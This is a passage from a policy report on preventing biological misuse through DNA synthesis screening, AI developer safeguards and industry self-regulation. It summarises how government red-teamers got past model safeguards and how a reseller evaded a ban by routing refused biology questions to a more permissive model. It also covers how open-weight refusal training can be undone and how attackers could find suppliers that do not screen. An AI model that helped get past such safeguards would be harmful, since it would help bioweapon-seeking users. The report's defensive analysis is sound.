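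If 50 suppliers split the market equally, each has 2 per cent. A supplier that stopped screening and attracted all the small customers with a lower price would have five times its former sales. Others would copy it until about five of them were sharing that business. The prospect of a lawsuit might discourage them, especially if attackers knew which suppliers did not screen and went straight to them, but it would do little to deter a judgment-proof supplier.

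The number of DNA suppliers has probably grown. GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, put the number of gene-synthesis companies at only 40 to 50 in 2009. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, by Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), gives a recent count of more than 700 known providers of synthetic DNA and related products, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of company. Zakaria and colleagues also observe that suppliers that do little screening can offer lower prices, faster delivery and less paperwork.

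Small buyers also weaken the arrangement. In the model, customers are companies with market power, but universities and contract research firms buy a lot of DNA too. A single laboratory has almost no influence over its supplier, and it may care more about getting its order quickly than about the risk of a backlash.

Benchtop machines make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier receives an order that it could refuse. A drug company that buys DNA from careful suppliers has no influence over other people who own these machines. Manufacturers could still check who buys the machines and design them to make DNA only after a screening service has approved the sequence. That doesn't help with machines already sold without such a control.

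### How much of the market screens

The Consortium's five founders produced about 80 per cent of synthetic genes in 2009. In a 2018 statement, the Consortium still put its share of world capacity at about 80 per cent. Jaime Yassif of NTI uses the same share to estimate that about one in five orders goes unscreened. The 80 per cent figure warrants some caution because it has hardly changed while the industry has grown and the Consortium's membership has more than quadrupled.

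The share of sellers that screen is much lower. Only 69 of at least 700 known providers have screening that an outsider can identify, according to data that Zakaria and colleagues cite from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva. Others may screen without saying so. Both figures can be correct because the largest companies handle most of the orders.

For an honest customer, the share of orders is the more useful number. An attacker can choose where to buy, so the share of sellers matters more. If a fraction c of sellers screen perfectly, and a buyer approaches k of them at random, the chance that he reaches at least one that does not screen is

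1 − c^k

If 20 per cent of sellers do not screen and he tries five, the chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent.

| Share of sellers that screen | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Chance that a buyer who picks sellers at random reaches one that does not screen*

Even if 99 per cent of DNA suppliers screen their customers, a buyer who knows which ones don't needs only one try. Secrecy about who screens is therefore valuable. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes how Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, with enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which ones might fill a dangerous order. This goal conflicts somewhat with certification,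 because honest researchers need to know which suppliers have a certificate, and an attacker could use that information to look for one that doesn't.

Sentinel Bio also wants 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If meeting these goals meant that 80 per cent of sellers screened and 90 per cent of those stopped a dangerous order, a buyer who tried five sellers at random would still have an 81 per cent chance of finding one that filled it. Getting the DNA would not by itself give him a working pathogen.

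Reporting refused orders could considerably improve the odds of stopping a dangerous buyer. Suppose again that 80 per cent of sellers screen perfectly, but that half of all refusals lead the police to the buyer before he tries again. His chance of success within five tries falls from 67 to 33 per cent. Without reporting, about 92 per cent of sellers would have to screen perfectly to achieve the same reduction. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper from a commission on biotechnology that Congress set up, pointed out that American law did not require suppliers to report the orders they refused.

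### Tests of suppliers and software

Zakaria and colleagues cite the main independent test of suppliers, in which 36 of 38, including 12 of 13 Consortium members, filled test orders for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. This result contradicts the assumption, used in much of the calculation above, that a supplier that screens will stop a dangerous order. If suppliers fill dangerous orders at that rate, Consortium membership would hardly matter.

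Recent tests of the software are more encouraging. Horvitz (2026) tested four programs on sequences redesigned with AI in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two detected the sequences reliably, and the other two improved after upgrades. Mehta and Hopkins also describe encouraging results from benchmarks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, developed for screening software.

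The test of suppliers is stronger evidence about protection in practice because it covered the whole process, including the customer check and the decision to ship. It also suggests that the Consortium needed to keep testing its members after they joined. An industry body may be reluctant to do this because the members who pay for it would risk failing the tests.

NSCEB adds that screening is unlikely to stop a sophisticated group, which could make DNA without a commercial supplier. Screening is mainly useful against people with less skill and equipment, who are also more numerous.

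### American funding conditions and pending bills

For years the American government only recommended screening. In 2024 it issued a framework that would have made researchers with federal grants buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that the framework be replaced within 90 days. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which come into full force in October 2027.

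Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders of 50 bases or more with software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both suppliers and software, and this testing should address the lack of retesting in the Consortium. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work.

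Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole university. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government.

The policy does not apply to privately funded research. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy does not require it.

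In von Engelhardt and Maurer's terms, the government acts as a very large customer demanding a strict standard. But it has left out the single homing clause, which would have required each supplier to apply that standard to all its other customers. Suppliers may do so anyway if one system is cheaper to run than two. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) summarises interviews from the journal *Science* with biologists who welcomed the policy but had reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that laboratories already own many benchtop machines that the policy does not cover. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines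 but does not require them to.

Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private customers. The Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, comes from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill lists audits and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. NTI wants Congress to merge this bill with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. Legislators in California and New York have also introduced screening bills.

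### Britain, Europe and the rest of the world

In October 2024, Britain published guidance on checking sequences and customers that also covers benchtop DNA synthesizers. Compliance is voluntary, and unlike the United States, Britain has not tied research funding to it.

The European Commission proposed a much stronger law in December 2025. Its Biotech Act would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders and report suspicious ones, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over disagreements about genetically modified organisms.

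China has no national screening policy, although BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two of its large suppliers, belong to the Consortium. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS that the suppliers they used did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues think many of these suppliers lack money, clear rules or any policy to follow, rather than being opposed to screening. They recommend asking these suppliers for basic checks first, because demanding the most advanced methods might drive them away.

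Mehta and Hopkins hope that American rules will spread through trade. American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins think American regulation could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That would be a large gain against careless or impulsive buyers, but a determined attacker would look for a supplier with no American customers.

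### What suppliers need from governments

In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. A supplier that already screens has a commercial reason to want such a law, because it would impose the same cost on competitors that now undercut its prices. The signatories also want one national standard instead of a different law in each state.

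Suppliers also need an agreed list of what to look for. When the US health department consulted on its draft guidance in 2009 and 2010, some respondents asked it to provide a database of dangerous sequences. It refused because nobody could yet say reliably which sequences from unregulated organisms were dangerous. Under the 2026 policy, NIST will maintain the official list, so firms will no longer have to decide for themselves. IBBIS and SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, also offer free screening software. SecureDNA compares orders in encrypted form, so customers don't have to reveal their research and nobody can read the list of dangerous sequences.

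Helping suppliers judge their customers has proved harder. Respondents to the same consultation suggested a list of approved buyers, but the department rejected the idea because suppliers would have to share their customer lists and somebody would have to update the approved list constantly. Suppliers may also hesitate to report a customer who is probably innocent, since their business depends on trust. The new policy should make reporting easier by setting standard procedures. But suppliers can still check an unfamiliar customer only against public records and the lists that governments choose to share, and someone planning a first attack may not appear in any of them.

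## AI developers as gatekeepers

A DNA supplier usually knows little about a customer beyond what is on a form and in a few orders. A company that serves an AI model over the internet can read weeks of a customer's questions, including mistakes and changes of plan. It can refuse to help at any point in a project or close the customer's account. It has these powers only while the model runs on computers it controls, and some developers release models that anyone can download and run elsewhere.

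### How a developer can police its users

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The model can judge a request only by what the user tells it, and in biology someone designing a vaccine may ask the same question as someone designing a weapon. A cautious model will therefore refuse some requests from honest researchers.

Several developers also use classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people, because so few users are dangerous. Suppose a service handles a million biology conversations a day and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations will flag about 1,009 a day, of which about 1,000 are harmless. Blocking one answer only slightly inconveniences an innocent user, but banning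 everyone the classifier flagged would be indefensible, so people have to investigate before banning anyone.

Investigators can look at a whole account instead of one conversation, and can connect accounts that share payment details or internet addresses. This sometimes exposes a project that the user has spread over many harmless-looking sessions. Anthropic's investigators get leads from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. These investigations reduce users' privacy. Some business customers therefore buy "zero data retention", which means the developer doesn't keep their conversations, so investigators have little to examine.

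A developer can use identity checks to learn who its customers are and where they work, but not what they intend. The checks exclude people who need anonymity or lack the right documents. They also allow a developer to offer more to people it trusts. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes several tiers of access, with stricter checks for riskier tools, and suggests criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. Vetted researchers would get fewer refusals in exchange for paperwork and closer oversight. Scientists at well-known universities would probably qualify easily, while an independent researcher or a small foreign laboratory might not. Vetting is also weak against insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and he would presumably have passed vetting.

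When a developer finds serious misuse, it can ban the user and tell the authorities. A ban cuts off the developer's help, but the person can still continue without it.

### How much the models help novices

Controlling access to a model prevents attacks only if the model would have helped the attacker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models give such help in the trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that resembled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

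Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

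AI helped novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of difficult biology problems to 57 people, of whom 47 had a scientific background but none had experience with complex biological experiments. Those who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well.

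The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for producing a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gave no comparison figures. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with PhD biologists. The agents did at least as well on well-documented technical steps but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity.

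Together, these results suggest that AI in 2025 made experiments much easier to plan but not much easier to carry out. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues criticized research on the danger as early-stage and often speculative. The later trials partly address that criticism, but the models they tested are now well over a year old. Hong and Zhang also studied novices, and trained biologists, who already have the manual skills, might gain more from a better plan. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer rule out that its newest models would meaningfully help sophisticated users, though it had ruled this out for its 2025 models.

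### How well the safeguards hold

AISI's researchers pose as attackers to test developers' safeguards. By late 2025 they had defeated the safeguards of every system they tested, although some systems had become much harder to defeat. In one comparison, an expert took about ten minutes to get past a leading model's safeguards on requests related to biological weapons, using a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for another leading model released six months later. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that worked even against the best-defended systems.

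Developers differ widely in how well they protect their models. AISI found that basic methods anyone could look up defeated the safeguards on some recent models, while the safeguards on others withstood specialists for many hours. The difference depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into safeguards, and more capable models were not reliably better protected.

Safeguards that usually work can still fail against someone who keeps trying. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past them about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 7 per cent. A developer that closed the account after two attempts would reduce the attacker's overall chance from 50 to about 13 per cent. But an attacker who could open four more accounts would have ten attempts again.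 Account bans therefore depend on new accounts being hard to get, which developers have not achieved. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the users quickly switched to another group.

Imperfect safeguards can still limit the help an attacker gets. Anthropic found a researcher using its models to plan experiments that would adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so he did all of it on the company's weakest ones. Anthropic judged that these models had given him mostly clerical help with planning and analysing data. The company was assessing its own product, but its judgment fits the poor results of older models in the laboratory.

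### What developers have caught

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the misuse they find. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, only some of its bans in that period. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began reporting, and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Those networks included scammers, hackers and government propagandists. Nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected, so these counts cannot show what share the companies catch.

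Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases. Anthropic knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private company. In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

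In other cases, Anthropic caught the users only after they had made heavy use of its models:

- The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, Anthropic's model, over several weeks.
- An unauthorised reseller exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, on behalf of more than a dozen customers. One of them got a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour.
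- Engineers in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation software that worked without Claude.

In the remaining two biological cases, researchers redesigned toxins and studied venoms. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't separate good from bad uses of such research, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

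All five biological cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not accuse any of them of intending harm. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how well a developer would detect a lone attacker, who might be worse at hiding but might also ask far fewer questions. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases instead of a representative sample. A better test would be to plant realistic suspicious accounts and count how many the developer found, much as researchers sent test orders to DNA suppliers.

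### Warning other developers

A user banned by one developer can go to another, just as a buyer refused by one DNA supplier can try the next. The operator of the platform for life scientists returned to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban. He then changed the platform to send a competitor's more permissive model the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Other offenders combine several models from the start, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

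Each developer sees only the part of a project that passes through its own service, so companies can learn a lot from each other. Anthropic told other AI companies and governments about the platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led the company to investigate a Cambodian group. OpenAI then passed further information to other companies and the authorities.

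American antitrust law can treat an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott, so it is safer for AI developers to share facts about a threat and each decide independently whom to ban. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, and Congress added a specific exemption in 2015. The statement and the exemption both dealt with computer attacks, so a company that wants to warn competitors about a suspicious biologist has less legal certainty.

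Privacy law also limits what companies can share. American law restricts when communications companies may disclose the content of people's messages. They may tell the government about an emergency that threatens someone's life, but a vague suspicion may not qualify. It is unclear how fully these rules apply to conversations with an AI model. European law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data. Companies can reduce these problems by sharing payment details and IP addresses instead of conversations, but their competitors then have less evidence to judge.

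Sharing warnings also makes mistakes more harmful. If one developer wrongly bans a scientist, he can use another developer's model, but a shared warning could shut him out of all the best ones. Since most flags are false alarms, sharing them before anyone investigates would mostly spread false accusations.

### Which misuse a developer has reason to stop

Some misuse hurts the developer or its paying customers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a campaign by Alibaba to train Alibaba's models on Claude's answers. Even without a legal requirement, a developer has good reason to stop competitors from copying its product and criminals from stealing its customers' passwords and running up their bills.

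Other misuse mostly harms people who have no relationship with the developer. A company in China used Claude to run fake dating-app personas that talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks. The company behind the fraud bought the AI services, and its victims may never have dealt with Anthropic. If a model helped an attacker cause a pandemic, nearly all the victims would be strangers to its developer.

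AISI found that biological misuse was one of the best-defended areas, although commercial incentives alone would produce strong safeguards against copying and theft and weak ones against biological weapons. Blocking biological misuse may cost relatively little, since few customers need the most dangerous information. Developers may also fear what governments would do to the industry after an attack, as von Engelhardt and Maurer's model predicts for buyers of DNA. Some developers' leaders also plainly believe the danger is real.

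Fear of a backlash and personal conviction are weaker motives when the customers are worth more. Blocking every question about toxins or viruses would drive away drug companies and universities, which might move to a less careful competitor. The platform that evaded Anthropic's ban treated refusals as a defect in the service and removed them for its customers. A strict developer can therefore lose business without preventing the research. AISI found large differences between developers, which suggests that these motives don't affect all of them equally.

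### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download. Someone with a copy can run it on private computers, where the developer can't read their questions or close their account. The user can also disable any separate classifier and cheaply undo the training that made the model refuse. The developer can't recall the copies or fix a weakness in them.

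The best open models are several months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average lag in general ability since January at four months. In October it put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, had compared two earlier open models with closed ones.

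| Published | Ability measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Epoch AI) | General | about 3 months |
| May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 (AISI) | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

*Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones*

AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. None of these figures measures biology separately, and AISI warned against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

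Open models also come with weaker safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

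Strict developers may also unintentionally help open models catch up. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities, even if few of those answers concern biology or hacking. The stronger model's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. If the new model's developer releases its weights, abilities that the original developer had guarded become available to everyone.

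Safeguards on closed models can still delay wide access to dangerous abilities. AISI calls the period before such an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Righetti's estimates give a rough idea of its value. In his scenario, AI raises the yearly risk of a large engineered epidemic from 0.15 to about 1 per cent. If closed models had perfect safeguards and open models caught up six months later, the delay would avoid about 0.4 percentage points of risk in total. The yearly risk would then rise to about 1 per cent unless governments and companies had used the six months to improve DNA screening, vaccines or outbreak monitoring.

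Safeguards are also rare on specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins. Only 3 per cent of 375 such tools had any, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary by a British think tank. About 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open-source. Restricting the tools may become less effective. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI programming agents could help people modify such tools or build their own.

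### The case for open release

Supporters of open models argue that these models help defenders. A hospital or security company can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to a developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. Researchers can study the weights directly, and AISI uses open models for some of its safety work. Users also don't have to worry that a developer will change or withdraw a model they depend on.

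Defenders benefit most from open models when they can act as fast as attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. It did this before users had received the fixes. A software company can use the same kind of model to find weaknesses earlier and can send out repairs within days. A health ministry that learned of a new pathogen would need much longer to test, make and distribute a vaccine. The argument that openness helps defenders is therefore weaker for pathogens than for software.

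Open models also protect people from private censorship. If every good model were closed, a few companies could decide which questions scientists were allowed to ask. Their rules already affect much harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A researcher in one of those countries may be unable to qualify for vetted access, even for a harmless project.

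A developer could answer part of this objection by publishing its rules, explaining its bans and letting users appeal to someone outside the company. Competition between closed developers also lets a wrongly banned researcher switch to another one, though an attacker can do the same. Neither remedy makes users as independent as they would be if they ran their own model.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a developer that waits can still release them later. Waiting is therefore easiest to justify when a model has a new and dangerous ability and defenders need time to prepare. This argument does not require keeping every model closed.

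Developers could also try to release models that lack the dangerous knowledge. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing certain data before training reduced the dangerous abilities of open protein models while leaving their useful abilities largely intact. However, someone who downloaded a model could sometimes restore the missing knowledge with further training.

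## Industry regulators and licensed private regulators

AI developers differ widely in how well they guard against misuse, and each largely decides how much to spend on safeguards. A body with authority over the whole industry could hold them all to one standard, so a careful developer would not lose customers to a careless one. This body could be a voluntary association, or a self-regulatory organisation that enforces its rules under a public supervisor. Alternatively, the government could license several private regulators and require firms to buy oversight from one of them. The chemical, nuclear and financial industries have long experience with the first two designs, while the third is still mostly a proposal.

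### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes.

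King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but a company could comply either by designing a cleaner process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. It relied instead on offers of help and embarrassment at meetings of chief executives, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on each other.

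King and Lenox tested the programme with government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with unusually dirty plants were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress that the programme had not caused.

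A later study gave a worse result. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined. It estimated that members' plants produced 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the gap equalled roughly four years of reductions.

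The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. The main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) is that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method gave an effect in the same direction but less than a quarter as large. A likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and attracts publicity, while emissions mostly harm other people and are hard to see. Weak safeguards against misuse are more like emissions, because they save the company money and outsiders may not notice them until an attack.

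King and Lenox point out that the association was trying to protect the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion as well as by reducing pollution. Membership could also hide poor performers by making all companies look alike. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Both pollution studies cover the years before that change.

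### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shared its private assessment of a plant with the Commission, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored its peers could therefore lose all its income from a plant, whereas a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care risked only its membership.

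The evidence for INPO is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American operator joined, so nobody could compare members with non-members, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Differences between the two industries may have helped INPO too. There were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and public regulation limited competition among them. Nuclear operators also share the cost of a large accident under the Price-Anderson Act, so each has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Still, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later summarised research on self-regulation and also said that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial checks.

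Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, but they compete fiercely. They already have a voluntary association, the Frontier Model Forum, which included every major American developer except xAI in April 2026. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, says that the forum lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and a public supervisor. Voluntary rules are weakest when following them would make a company fall behind its competitors. Thomas describes how Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

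### A self-regulatory organisation with a public supervisor

Every American brokerage firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by the industry.

FINRA drafts the rules. A major change goes through public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA's staff inspect members and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

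This arrangement has failed at times. In 1994 a scandal broke over securities dealers who kept their profit margins wide by avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. The SEC then made FINRA's predecessor give the public more seats on its board. Regulators also failed for years to stop Bernie Madoff's enormous fraud. Critics also complain that FINRA has a financial interest in punishing people because it keeps the fines it collects. Thomas thinks about a dozen AI developers would be easier for regulators to watch than thousands of brokers, although each developer would have far more influence over its regulator.

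In his example of how such a body might handle biological risk, a developer's new model scores above a set threshold on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The developer must then run further tests and show adequate results before releasing the model. If the developer releases it anyway, the industry body can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the industry body does nothing, the supervising agency can go to court itself, a step that had no equivalent in Responsible Care.

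### Competing private regulators

FINRA has no competitor, so a firm that finds it slow or clumsy cannot go elsewhere. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes several licensed private regulators instead. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.) The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government held all of them to the same results.

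A private regulator could write rules, monitor its clients and fine them. The government would monitor the regulators and could restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better ways to test AI, because a regulator with a cheaper or faster method would win clients. They doubt that governments can hire enough engineers to invent such methods themselves. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a poorer country could rely partly on checks that richer countries had already made.

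The main example is the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. The government would set a deadline for every developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced), open or closed, to hire a licensed company to attack the model's safeguards. A group of experts would license only companies whose testing justified "high confidence" that the model did not make it easier for people outside governments to produce listed biological agents.

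The government would find it much harder to judge results here than with self-driving cars, which crash often enough for it to compare one regulator's clients with another's. Attacks with engineered viruses are so rare that a strict regulator and a useless one will nearly always have the same record of no attacks. The experts would have to judge the quality of the tests instead. Thomas objects that they would then need to develop and run their own tests, duplicating the private regulators' work. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need technical staff, and that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators.

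### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system of private regulation that developers could choose to join. A government commission would license private bodies to set standards and audit participating developers once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

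Ball argues that telephone and electricity companies are not held liable for the crimes people commit with their services, and that AI will become just as basic to the economy. In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *On Private Governance*, he argued that nobody yet knows how to govern AI, and that private bodies should therefore experiment, since they can change their rules quickly and cannot imprison anyone.

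The value of this protection depends on how much developers have to fear from lawsuits. For a developer with $50 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a user will cause a disaster costing more than that, protection would be worth $50 million a year if courts always held the developer responsible, but only $10 million if they did so in one case in five. If meeting the standards cost $100 million a year, the developer would need another reason to join either way, such as protection from smaller lawsuits or a better reputation with customers. Ball's scheme therefore works best where courts are likely to hold developers responsible, although he proposed it because he doesn't trust courts to handle such cases well.

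The protection would also leave insurers with little reason to look for misuse risks. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage or fewer than a set number of deaths. Without that limit, the victims of a mass-casualty attack would usually have no claim against a certified developer whose safeguards had failed.

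### The race to the laxest auditor

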